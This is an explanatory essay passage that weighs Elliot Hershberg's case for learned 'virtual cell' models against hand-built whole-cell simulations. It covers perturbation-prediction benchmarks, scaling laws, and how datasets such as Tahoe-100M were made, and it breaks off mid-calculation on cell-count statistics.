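# Elliot Hershberg on virtual cells, scaling and biological data

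## Why Hershberg thinks cells may be learned instead of programmed

A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict how a living cell behaves, such as how it responds to a drug or to the loss of a gene. The term dates from around the turn of the century, and the ambition is somewhat older. The first researchers built their models by hand, writing equations for each process that biologists had already worked out. Many laboratories and companies now prefer to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, on measurements from millions of cells, so that it learns the patterns from the data. If this works, a biologist could try thousands of ideas on the model and test only the promising ones in the lab.

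Elliot Hershberg, who writes the newsletter The Century of Biology, is among the method's best-known explainers and has money at stake in it. Hershberg has a PhD in genetics from Stanford, spent over a decade working on basic biology, cancer vaccines and genomics software, and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Amplify, where he helps lead its fund for biology companies. Most of the argument below comes from the newsletter's *What Are Virtual Cells?* (June 2025), which opens with a warning that its author is not a journalist and holds positions in companies. Amplify has invested in Tahoe, which produced a dataset that Hershberg cites as a sign that cell models improve with more data. A footnote discloses the stake. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Amplify gains if people believe that more cell data means better models, which is one of the claims in dispute.

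### What a cell model has to predict

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes. A liver cell differs from a neuron largely in which genes it uses, and how heavily. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and many of those copies serve as instructions for making proteins. Gene expression is how actively a cell uses each gene, and biologists usually measure it by counting RNA molecules. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts them separately for each of many cells and produces a large table, with a row for every cell, a column for every gene (humans have about 20,000) and a count in each box.

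The method destroys the cells, so each row is a single snapshot. In *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026), the biologist Alex Plesa complained that researchers have come to equate a cell's "state" with the genes active in it at one moment, because that is what their instruments can measure.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as adding a drug or turning a gene up or down with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In The Century of Biology's *On AI Infrastructure in Biology* (November 2025), Hershberg observed that people now use the term "virtual cell" mainly for the narrow task of predicting a cell's new row in the table after a perturbation. The favoured tool is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots.

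### Cells built by hand

Hershberg begins his case for learning with an admiring history of the alternative, programming a cell. In 1984 the Yale biophysicist Harold Morowitz proposed sequencing the smallest known bacterium, simulating each of its roughly 600 genes, and treating every mismatch between simulation and experiment as a gap in molecular biology. An early attempt covered 127 genes and barely resembled the real organism. In 2008 Markus Covert, a bioengineer at Stanford, took up the problem with *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with one of the smallest genomes known. Covert and two graduate students spent two years visiting libraries and scanning nearly a thousand papers for facts about it, and filled the gaps with assumptions and measurements from other species. *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, a later review, reports that the resulting model had 1,900 parameters and nearly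 3,000 pages of code.

The model consists of 28 modules, one for each major process, and each uses mathematics suited to that process. The metabolism module solves for a balanced set of reaction rates, while the transcription module, which copies genes into RNA, treats the copying as a series of random events. The modules share a record of the cell's condition. According to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, this record has 16 variables, which hold data such as the number of copies of each RNA and protein. At the start of each simulated second, every module reads the record and calculates the changes from its own process, assuming that the other 27 processes do not change anything during that second. The results update the record for the next second. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that one division takes about ten hours in both the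 simulation and the living cell, so simulating a division takes about 36,000 of these one-second steps.

In a real cell, all the processes happen at once. The scheme works only if they hardly affect one another within a second, and for years Covert had no evidence of that. He called the assumption "a leap of faith." The first simulations bore almost no relation to reality, and the team had to adjust the model for more than a year to make them realistic.

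Covert's group published the result as *A whole-cell computational model predicts phenotype from genotype* (2012). The model accounted for every gene with a known function. The simulated cell grew and divided roughly as the real one does, its gene expression correlated with measurements, and its metabolic quantities were within a factor of ten of measured values, which is a loose standard. The team called the model a first draft. Nobody could check some of its predictions, because the organism is tiny, resists antibiotics and has few laboratory tools available for studying it.

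Yet the errors turned out to be useful. *A forecast for large-scale, predictive biology* (Covert, Gillies and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group compared the simulated and measured growth of bacterial strains that each lacked one working gene. They used the comparison to predict the working speeds of three enzymes, then confirmed the predictions by measuring the enzymes. A model made of named parts can be repaired this way because a wrong result can be traced to a particular wrong number.

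Covert's laboratory moved on to *Escherichia coli*, which has a genome eight times as long and more than 4,000 genes. In 2021 the model represented 1,214 of them, or about 30 percent. Hershberg reports 43 percent, but *Multi-scale models of whole cells* gives that figure as a share of the well-annotated genes only. Morrison, Covert and colleagues used the model to check decades of published measurements against one another and found that they could not all be true. The reported output of the cell's ribosomes, which make proteins, was too low for the bacterium to double as fast as it does. Ahn-Horst, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *An expanded whole-cell model of E. coli*, later added some of the regulation that adjusts the bacterium's growth to new surroundings. Covert told Hershberg that a "Turing test moment" is near, when no *E. coli* biologist could reliably tell the simulation's output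 from an experiment's. That is a forecast by the model's builder, and Hershberg cites no such test.

The most impressive result of this kind came after Hershberg's essay. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the whole life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that geneticists had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Covert's first model tracked quantities, and this one also tracks where things are as the chromosome copies itself and the membrane grows and pinches in two. It reproduced the measured doubling time, RNA lifetimes and number of ribosomes. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reported that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real 105-minute cycle, and that a run took six days on two graphics processors. The team refined the model against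 experiments as they went and used imaging data to constrain its growth, so the close match is partly a fit to data and only partly a prediction.

Hand-built models are still advancing, but much more in detail than in the size of the cell they simulate. A human cell has billions of DNA letters, compared with half a million in the modeled cell, and tens of thousands of genes, many of them poorly understood. Hershberg thinks it may take faith to believe that a mechanistic model of a human cell is possible, and the evidence since 2025 gives little reason to disagree.

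### The case for learning the program

Hershberg borrows the alternative from Andrej Karpathy, who was leading Tesla's self-driving work when he published the essay "Software 2.0" in 2017. Software 1.0 is code that people write, and Software 2.0 is the wider set of programs that a neural network can learn from examples. The network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its numbers to reduce its errors. Hershberg gives the example of detecting kittens in photographs. A programmer who starts with rules about pointed ears will soon find too many exceptions to handle, while a network trained on labelled pictures can do better than people. Karpathy argued that for many problems, collecting examples of the right answer is far easier than writing down how to reach it. Hershberg suspects that a cell is the purest case of such a problem, and describes the long tuning of Covert's first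 model as "gradient descent by hand."

Biology already has one major success of this type. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades nobody could write a program that reliably derived the shape from the chain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do it from structures that experimenters had deposited in a public databank. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

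Hershberg has since written about how modeling cells differs from predicting protein folding, in *CSHL* (The Century of Biology, June 2026), an account of a conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Protein folding offered a clear, static task and plenty of data, Hershberg notes, whereas living systems are always in motion and span scales from single DNA letters to whole organs. The comparison has another difficulty, which Hershberg does not raise. Sanjay Srivatsan, in *Virtual cells*, credits much of AlphaFold's success to an evolutionary clue (amino acids that touch tend to change together across species) and to a network whose design reflects knowledge of the domain. AlphaFold is good evidence that learning can beat equations, but weaker evidence for the stronger thesis that Hershberg takes up next, that learning does best with human knowledge left out.

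### The bitter lesson and its missing premise

That thesis comes from a 2019 blog post by Richard Sutton, a Canadian AI researcher. Sutton wrote that the "bitter lesson" of 70 years of AI is that general methods which exploit computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. Computing power looks fixed over the span of one project, so researchers can improve their programs only by adding knowledge. Over a slightly longer span, the price of computation collapses, and the methods that can use the most of it perform best. Hand-built knowledge then becomes a hindrance, because it complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Hershberg's example is language, where decades of careful linguistic models gave way to the transformer, a general-purpose network trained on text from the internet.

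Sutton's argument is incomplete for cells because its premise concerns the price of computation, and computation also needs data. A chess program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself. Language models needed human text, but people had already written it and put it online. No amount of computing power will reveal how a kidney cell reacts to a compound nobody has tested on one, so someone has to grow the cells, dose them and measure what happens.

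Hershberg claims in The Century of Biology that learned models have beaten mechanistic ones in practically every domain "with sufficient data." To explain where the data will come from, Hershberg adds a second exponential trend to Sutton's falling cost of computing. The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen even faster than the cost of computing under Moore's law. Single-cell experiments also use sequencing machines to count RNA molecules, so cheaper sequencing makes large tables of gene expression affordable.

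This premise is weaker than the one it supplements. Cheap sequencing lowers the cost of reading a cell's RNA, but it does much less to lower the cost of culturing and perturbing the cell, and it does not help measure the many properties that RNA does not record. More data also does not always add information, and the scientists whose programme Hershberg is defending conceded that much of the biological data in public archives may be redundant for training. Experiments will therefore have to test whether Hershberg's version holds. In 2024 simple formulas beat the early cell models at predicting the effects of perturbations, and in 2025 a newer model, State, looked better.

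The labour that Covert-style simulations require is another argument for Hershberg's view. These simulations can also use cheaper computation, as the six-day bacterium shows, but people must still read a thousand papers and decide what to believe, and that work is not getting cheaper at anything like the same rate. For an organism with tens of thousands of genes, it may be the main limit, and a learned model avoids most of it.

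### The AI virtual cell, step by step

Bunne, Roohani and colleagues set out this programme in *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It grew out of a workshop for AI researchers and cell biologists held by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Bunne and colleagues argued that hand-built models fall short because cells work on many scales at once, their processes involve huge numbers of interacting parts, and small causes can have large effects. They proposed replacing these models with a set of connected foundation models.

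The design is built on the universal representation, a learned list of numbers that gives each molecule or cell a position in a common space. Similar cells should be close together in that space, whichever laboratory, species or instrument the data came from. Bunne and colleagues build these representations in layers. DNA, RNA and proteins are all strings of letters, so a network can learn about them as language models learn about text, by guessing hidden letters. A cell's representation then combines those of its molecules with their quantities and, where measured, their locations and times. Another layer represents how cells are arranged in a tissue. Hershberg compares the scheme to nested dolls. The cell layer would rely at first on RNA counts, simply because they are the most plentiful data.

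Two kinds of tools operate on the representations. A manipulator takes the representation of a cell state and returns a representation of the state after some change. A decoder turns a representation into something a person can read, such as a table of gene expression or a synthetic microscope image.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what an untested compound does to liver cancer cells. The researcher first measures RNA counts in untreated cells. An encoder network *E* converts one cell's counts, *x*, into a representation, *z* = *E*(*x*). Another network converts the compound's chemical properties into a list of numbers, *d*. The manipulator *M* combines the two and returns the predicted state of the treated cell, *z*′ = *M*(*z*, *d*). People can't read *z*′ directly, so a decoder *D* translates it into predicted RNA counts, *x*′ = *D*(*z*′). The researcher then compares *x*′ with *x*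 gene by gene, and might see a predicted drop in the activity of cell division genes and a rise in that of stress genes. A different decoder might use the same *z*′ to estimate whether the cell survives.

The manipulator is the hard part. It learns from experiments in which people perturbed real cells and then sequenced them. Sequencing kills the cell, so no dataset contains the same cell before and after a perturbation. The manipulator therefore has to learn how a population of untreated cells maps onto a population of treated ones.

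Bunne and colleagues also want each prediction to come with a measure of confidence. One way is to train several copies of the model and measure how much their answers differ, though copies trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer. Where the copies disagree, the researcher runs the real experiment and adds the result to the training data. This approach is attractive because it could cover so many questions. In *The new era of predictive biology*, Jacob Kimmel (2026) estimates that testing every pair of genes in one simple cell line would take around a hundred million experiments.

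As of 2025, the parts of the proposal had progressed unevenly. Yanay Rosen, one of its lead authors, told Hershberg that networks that place cells in a common space can already do things simpler methods cannot. Hershberg judged that the data and models had so far been insufficient for predicting how a perturbed cell changes.

### A vague name, and prediction without understanding

Critics have complained that nobody knows what a virtual cell is, and Hershberg largely agrees. At the most superficial level, he writes, the term is "a buzz word," useful for raising excitement and money because it can mean so many things. Srivatsan, who runs a laboratory at the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, believes that a virtual cell is possible but points out that AlphaFold had a defined input, a defined output and an accepted way to score the result. Srivatsan asks what the cell's equivalent of an amino acid sequence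 is, and what the model should predict, at what resolution in space and time.

The narrow meaning that Hershberg recorded in November 2025 resolves these questions by shrinking the goal. The model takes a cell's RNA counts and a perturbation as input and outputs new RNA counts. Srivatsan notes that the counts omit several kinds of RNA and contain little information about a cell's shape, its position in a tissue or the chemical tags that switch its proteins on and off. Even a model that performed this task perfectly would leave much of the cell unmodelled.

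The other objection is more fundamental, and Hershberg partly concedes it too. If the programme succeeds, biologists will have an accurate model of the cell and "we just wouldn't understand it!" Bunne and colleagues accept that they may have to give up fully mechanistic models. Covert and colleagues consider that a serious loss, since machine learning tends to obscure the causes of whatever it predicts. They recall an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience to study the chip from an old Atari games console. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time and noted which games stopped working. The data were complete and exact, but they wrongly suggested that the chip contained "Donkey Kong transistors." Fine and Groh (2026), in *Philosophy of Biology*, likewise look to theory for help with the very large datasets that biology now produces.

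Kimmel, a co-founder of the biotechnology company NewLimit, rejects the premise. He holds that to predict a system's future state is to understand it, and that a catalogue of parts was only ever a means to that end. He accepts that predictive biologists therefore care more about how much one measurement tells them about another than about direct causes. This is hard to defend as a general position. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm. Drug designers want to intervene, and a correlation may be worthless for that. The position is stronger for models that learn from perturbation experiments, because their training data include the results of interventions. Even so, such a model gives little help in working out why it failed, whereas Covert's group could trace an error to an enzyme and measure it.

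Hershberg replies that understanding could come afterwards. Biologists would use the manipulators and decoders to experiment on the model itself, at a scale no laboratory could match, and check the interesting results in real cells. Hershberg also thinks the two routes may converge. Mechanistic modellers may take up AI methods (Covert's laboratory was early to use deep learning on microscope images), and as the learned models grow to include more than RNA, they may acquire separate modules for separate processes and become rather like Covert's. Bunne and colleagues already recommend building some biological knowledge into their networks. Expecting the routes to converge is sensible, but it sits uneasily with the bitter lesson. Sutton said that human knowledge and general methods need not conflict but tend to in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other.

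## Whether cell models improve with more data and computing power

Hershberg separates two tasks for cell models, and more data has helped the easier one far more than the harder one. The easier task is to use a cell's RNA counts to identify its type, determine whether it is diseased, and find which cells in other datasets it resembles. The harder task, perturbation prediction, is to predict how those counts will change when someone perturbs the cell.

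In The Century of Biology, Hershberg's example of success at placement is TranscriptFormer, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative trained on over 112 million cells from 12 species separated by as much as 1.5 billion years of evolution. Biologists already use shared maps of this kind to discover new cell types and to study how cells evolved. Hershberg concludes that there seems to be enough data for placement.

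It is less clear whether still more would help. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that Geneformer, another model of this kind, trained on about 104 million human cells, improved smoothly as its developers added parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026), in *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that well-designed models trained on smaller datasets could perform just as well, and often performed better on new data. Both results can be true, because Geneformer's improvement was measured by its error on its training task, and a model can get better at that task without becoming more useful to a biologist.

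### Simple rules against early models

Perturbation prediction went badly at first. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, five of them foundation models. They used data from an experiment on a human leukaemia cell line in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits and scored each prediction by its distance from the measurements, √Σ(predicted − observed)², summed over the 1,000 most active genes.

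The comparison used two very simple rules. The "no change" rule predicts that the cell will look just like an untreated one. The additive rule adds, on a logarithmic scale, the changes that the two genes each caused alone.

Suppose that turning up gene A raises the log expression of a third gene by 1.0, and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5. The additive rule predicts that turning up both will raise it by 1.5. (With base-2 logarithms, the third gene's expression would be about 2.8 times as high.) If the experiment shows a rise of only 0.9, the difference of −0.6 is the interaction between A and B. A model has to learn such interactions to predict better than the additive rule.

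All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, partly because the rule is usually right. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4 percent. A model designed to predict these interactions will have a larger overall error than the additive rule if it is slightly less accurate on the other 96 percent.

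The additive rule can never find an interaction, so the team also tested whether the models could. None did better than the "no change" rule. That rule can compete here by accident. In the example, it predicts 0 where addition predicts 1.5, which counts as predicting that the genes dampen each other's effects. Most of the interactions the models predicted were also of this dampening type. The models seldom predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely correct. For most genes, three of the models gave predictions that did not vary across perturbations.

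Another test was to predict the effect of changing a gene that the model had never seen changed. Addition doesn't work for this, so the deep learning models were compared with the average of all the perturbed cells in the training data and with a small linear model. The linear model describes each measured gene and each perturbation with ten numbers, and learns a grid of weights that links the two lists. No deep learning model consistently beat either one. A version of the linear model that learned its descriptions of perturbations from an experiment on a different cell line did consistently outperform the others. Using descriptions of genes from foundation models trained on millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little. This contrast is probably the paper's most useful finding for Hershberg's argument, because it suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

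Eric Kernfeld, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, had found much the same across a broader range of datasets. Hershberg quotes Kernfeld's remark that "the natural predator of the methods developer is the benchmark developer." *Systema* likewise reports that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

In the early version of their paper, which Hershberg read, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues wrote that their results were not an argument against this line of research, and in the published version they call the problem an open challenge. They also acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

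In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* replied more directly that the scoring was at fault. Most genes barely respond to most perturbations, so average error may hardly distinguish an excellent prediction from an uninformative one. The study tested how well each of 13 measures separated known good answers from known bad ones on 14 datasets. On the measures that passed, deep learning beat the average, "no change" and linear rules, and in some cases the additive rule as well. This is good evidence that the early models had learned something, but weaker evidence that they had learned much, because most of those rules contain little or no information about the particular perturbation. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says "the jury is still out".

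### State

Hershberg bases his optimism on a later model, State, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California funded by technology philanthropists. *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with STATE* (Adduri, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), which describes the model, came out in the same month as Hershberg's essay. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), one of State's two parts was trained on 167 million unperturbed cells to learn how to represent cells, and the other was trained on more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 cell lines to learn how perturbations change them.

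State's main innovation is to predict a set of cells at a time. For example, untreated cells might contain between 2 and 8 copies of some RNA, with an average of 5, and a drug might raise the average to 6. A model that compares one untreated cell with one treated cell could get an 8 and a 4, and the drug would appear to halve the RNA. Comparing whole groups reveals the small rise. If both groups come from the same experiment, the quirks of that laboratory and day affect both and largely cancel out.

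Hershberg writes that once State accounts for this noise, its performance "appears to meaningfully increase with more data", and so Sutton's bitter lesson "starts to kick in". After training on Tahoe-100M, a collection of 100 million drug-treated cells, State could make a wider range of predictions. This is a modest claim, because a scaling law requires both that performance improve with more data and a measure of how much it improves for a given amount. Arc Institute's *Stack*, a later paper introducing a sister model, says more narrowly that State improves with more data "within that experimental setting", which leaves open how well the gains carry over to other settings.

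Other groups have since tested State, usually to show that their own model is better, so their comparisons call for some caution. *AROMA* (2026) tested whether models could predict if a gene would go up, go down or stay the same. It gave each category an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Across four human cell lines, State scored 0.95 or 0.96 on the genes that stayed the same. On the genes that changed, which a biologist running the experiment mostly wants to know about, it scored only 0.25 to 0.33 for those that went up and 0.23 to 0.52 for those that went down.

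*CellMSA* (2026) tested the two parts of State separately, on 100 gene perturbations in four cell lines. The part that predicts changes can take its input either from the part that learned from 167 million cells or directly from the RNA counts. Using the raw counts gave better results on two of four measures and worse results on the other two. The best combination, which used the new model's own representation, scored no higher than 0.433 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect. As in the earlier benchmark, training on millions of unperturbed cells helped little to predict the effects of perturbations.

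### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc also set up a public contest, the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. GEN reported that State served as the opening baseline. Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 of the cells, and gave entrants part of the results to train on. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions for the rest.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat naive baselines across all the measures, although they had improved at telling perturbations apart and at identifying which genes respond. The winning team, from BioMap Research, found that purely AI-based approaches also struggled to beat these baselines consistently, and fed its network simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*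 (2025) describes how a type of regression model from 1970 led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th.

The scoring was flawed as well. One of the three measures was the average error per gene, on which almost every team did worse than the baseline. Arc did not penalise scores below the baseline, so teams could ignore this measure however large their errors became. Another measure was based on whether each prediction was closer to the results of its own experiment than to those of the others, and entrants found that exaggerating all the predicted changes raised the score. gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that suitably transformed random data sometimes scored better than the top models.

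In November 2025 Hershberg wrote in The Century of Biology that the evaluation "seems to have gone slightly off the rails", and called cell models "far less performant than protein models". The criticism of the scoring was fair, and Arc accepted part of it by adding a prize for the best average rank on seven measures. Arc replied that tricks alone could not win, because a model still had to capture some real biology to score well on the measure of which genes respond. Even so, a model's place on the 2025 leaderboard is a poor guide to how well it predicts cells.

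Arc Institute's next contest, described in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), was harder and broader. Entrants had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines, and were judged on six measures. They were given no training set and saw only untreated cells from each line, but could train on any other data. This is closer to what biologists need, since many of the cells they care about are hard to perturb in a laboratory.

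DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina, the largest maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. According to the headline, the top seven teams all looked to real experiments for their answers. Illumina (2026) credits its own Billion Cell Atlas for the win, but it also sells the machines that produce such data. The result is consistent with the view that data is the main constraint but doesn't prove it, because the entries differed in their models as well as their data.

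### Why a larger model can stop helping

A formula that researchers use for language models makes the constraint easier to see:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's error on new examples, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because cells vary at random and instruments are imperfect. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many models.

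This example uses invented values that keep the arithmetic easy: E = 1, A = B = 10 and a = b = 0.5, with N in millions of parameters and D in millions of cells. A model with 100 million parameters and 25 million cells has an error of 1 + 10/√100 + 10/√25 = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The table shows how the error changes as the model grows.

| Parameters (millions) | Error with 25 million cells | Error with 100 million cells |
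|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 6,400 | 3.125 | 2.125 |

Each fourfold increase in size halves the model term, but with 25 million cells the data term stays at 2. Even an infinitely large model could not get below 3. The smallest model reaches 3 with four times the data.

Kendiukhov (2026) fitted a simpler version, with only the model term and a constant, to seven single-cell models ranging from 533 parameters to 340 million parameters. When the models were trained on 200,000 cells, their performance followed a clear power law. The task was to reconstruct hidden gene measurements, so the result supports scaling for learning what cells look like, but not for predicting how they change.

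In the formula, every example in D also adds information, but a thousand more cells given the same drug at the same dose mostly repeat one another. *Single-cell perturbation prediction near experimental reproducibility with GENESIS* (Conci, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight network, trained on Tahoe-100M, that predicts the cells' response from a description of the experiment. Its error was close to the difference between two runs of the same experiment, which is about as low as a useful error can go. It also stayed accurate with only a fraction of the cells or conditions. For questions of that kind, a huge model or many more similar cells would improve predictions little.

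### X-Cell and the right kind of data

Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug discovery company, seems to have run into the limit in the left-hand column of the table. According to Latent Space's *Bet on information*, the notes to a podcast interview with two of the company's scientists, Xaira trained increasingly large versions of its X-Cell model on one fairly small dataset. The test loss, or error on examples held back from training, stopped falling after 1.5 billion parameters, while the training loss, or error on the examples used for training, kept falling. This means that the larger models fit their training data more closely but were no better at predicting new examples.

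Xaira responded by running more experiments. In *X-Cell*, Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues describe a dataset of 25.6 million cells in 16 biological contexts, including stem cells, resting and activated immune cells, and cells turning into other types. In each context, the company reduced the activity of genes across the whole genome. According to Latent Space, this yielded about thirty times as much information, and models then began improving with scale again, up to one with 4.9 billion parameters.

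This kind of data helps to separate cause from correlation. If two genes rise and fall together only because a third controls both, turning one down should not affect the other. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model had benefited from perturbation data, possibly for the same reason.

The paper reports that X-Cell beat existing models by up to five times on the correlation between predicted and measured changes. The largest version also made predictions for cells outside its training data, including immune cells taken directly from human donors. However, the claim that it beat every baseline there applies after an extra step, in which the model adapts to untreated cells of the new type. This step is reasonable, since untreated cells are much easier to obtain than perturbed ones.

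The scaling law is less persuasive. Wang and colleagues write that perturbation prediction follows a power law with the same exponent as large language models. Xaira Therapeutics says on its own page that the law describes training loss, which falls in proportion to N^−0.32 across five models from 83 million to 3.1 billion parameters. By that formula, a model 37 times as large has about a third of the loss. But training loss had also kept falling on the smaller dataset while test loss did not, so a smooth curve for training loss cannot show that the new data removed the limit. The predictions for unfamiliar cells are better evidence, and a published curve for test loss would be better still.

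X-Cell is also an imperfect example of the bitter lesson, because its designers gave it a lot of existing biological knowledge, including a map of which proteins interact, descriptions of genes from a language model, and records of which genes cancer cells need to survive. The case supports Hershberg on the value of scale, provided the data grows too, but it is not evidence that scale makes such knowledge unnecessary.

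### Why proteins have scaled better

Ci Chu, who led the data collection at Xaira, says in Latent Space's *Causal Models Need Causal Data* (2026) that cell models lag behind protein models mainly because they lack data. Recent work on proteins supports this. In 2026, Biohub, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's research organisation, released ESM-C, a family of protein models that learn by guessing hidden amino acids.

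The previous generation, ESM-2, had shown diminishing returns as it grew. In Latent Space's *ESMFold2* (2026), Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, explains that the new models kept improving as they grew after the team added billions of sequences from metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample of soil, seawater or the human gut. The data was noisy but extremely diverse, and the improvement continued up to the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters. Biohub's structure predictor, which uses what ESM-C learned, also works without the alignments of related proteins that AlphaFold relied on, so it is a better example of the bitter lesson than AlphaFold was.

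Protein models were also limited by their data, and more data raised that limit. Rives's team could use natural protein sequences, which carry information about what works because they have survived billions of years of evolution. No comparable archive exists for perturbed human cells, so Xaira had to produce its 25.6 million examples in the laboratory.

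## Where the training data would come from

Cells have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, the archive of structures on which AlphaFold trained, partly because measurements of cells are harder to reuse. A given chain of amino acids usually folds into much the same shape, so once someone has measured it, others can rely on the result. But a measurement of how a cell responds to a drug holds only for that type of cell, at that dose, after that many hours.

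Public archives contain data on a great many cells. The review *Virtual cells: progress and challenges from mechanistic modeling to data-driven integration* lists one collection, Arc's scBaseCount, with more than 502 million cells from 27 organisms, and warns that such collections may overlap. But these are mostly cells observed as researchers found them, and data on perturbed cells are far rarer. When Arc Institute released Tahoe-100M in February 2025, it described the dataset as 50 times larger than all other public data on drug-treated cells, which implies that the rest covered about two million cells. The imbalance persists in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google model trained on 564 million cell profiles. The ten datasets used to train it on the effects of perturbations covered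 only 15,905 perturbations.

The number of possible perturbations is enormous. Turning down each human gene on its own takes about 20,000 tests. Testing every pair takes about 200 million (20,000 × 19,999 / 2), and testing every set of three takes about 1.3 trillion. These counts cover only one cell type at one moment and one dose. Hershberg uses a rough figure of ten trillion combinations from Aviv Regev, a pioneer of single-cell genomics. That is about enough to test every set of three in seven or eight cell types. At 100 cells per test, the pairs alone would require 20 billion cells, or 200 datasets the size of Tahoe-100M.

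Ambrose Carr, who runs the data team at Biohub, writes in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery* that measuring every combination is probably beyond current technology, so biologists must choose which problems to measure. A model can predict the rest if most combinations follow from simpler ones, and many do. Adding up the effects of single genes was nearly right for 96 percent of the cases that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined. The difficulty is choosing a sample from which the model can also learn about the other 4 percent.

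### Making Tahoe-100M

In *Accelerating genetic design* (The Century of Biology, 2023), Hershberg distinguished two ways to scale up experiments. A laboratory can use robots to run more of them, or it can measure more things in each one. Genomics is especially good at the second, because researchers can mix thousands of variants in one pool and use DNA labels to tell them apart. Hershberg's example was a Rice University project that took on 165,888 possible designs for a genetic circuit in one pooled experiment and labeled 95 percent of them.

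Tahoe-100M applies the same idea to drugs. According to Parse Biosciences' *Scaling Single Cell Discovery to 100 Million Cells*, the experimenters mixed 50 human cancer cell lines in equal proportions and grew the mixture in 96-well plates. On each plate, about 94 wells each received a different drug at the same dose, and two control wells received only the solvent. After 24 hours, the experimenters separated the cells and fixed them chemically.

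They then spent 14 days labelling the RNA so that they could trace it back to its cell. In the first round, every cell in a well receives the same DNA barcode, which records the drug and dose. The experimenters then mix the cells, distribute them at random among new wells, add another barcode and repeat. Two cells rarely take the same route through the wells, so the full set of barcodes identifies the cell. Three rounds with 96 barcodes each, for example, would allow 96³ routes, or about 885,000.

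Sequencing produced about 10,000 reads (short stretches of decoded RNA) per cell, or roughly a trillion for the finished dataset. Hershberg's point about the falling cost of sequencing matters most here, since few could have paid for a trillion reads at Human Genome Project prices. Software then used inherited differences in DNA to match each cell to its line, and discarded damaged cells and pairs of cells that had been read as one. Of an estimated 150 million cells that went in, 100.6 million remained.

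Hershberg describes the result as 60,000 drug perturbations, which makes it sound more varied than it is. The experiment used 379 drugs at three doses on 50 cell lines, or about 57,000 combinations. Each combination has about 1,700 cells on average, but the cells are unevenly spread among them. *PerturbRx* (2026), which counts repeats on different plates separately, gives a median of 1,210.

Amplify led Tahoe's funding round in August 2025, two months after Hershberg praised Tahoe's dataset in an essay and disclosed the partnership there. The dataset is useful regardless of who paid for it, with more than 250,000 downloads by January 2026 according to Biohub. Tahoe released it openly, so outsiders can check it.

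### How much information is in 100 million cells

With 10,000 reads for 20,000 genes, a single cell gives a very patchy picture of its own gene expression. Researchers therefore average over many cells. Suppose that a gene produces 0.5 counts per cell on average and that the counts vary only by chance, so that their variance is also 0.5. If a researcher compares *n* treated cells with *n* untreated ones, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its uncertainty, is

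√(0.5/*n* + 0.5/*n*) = 1/√*n*

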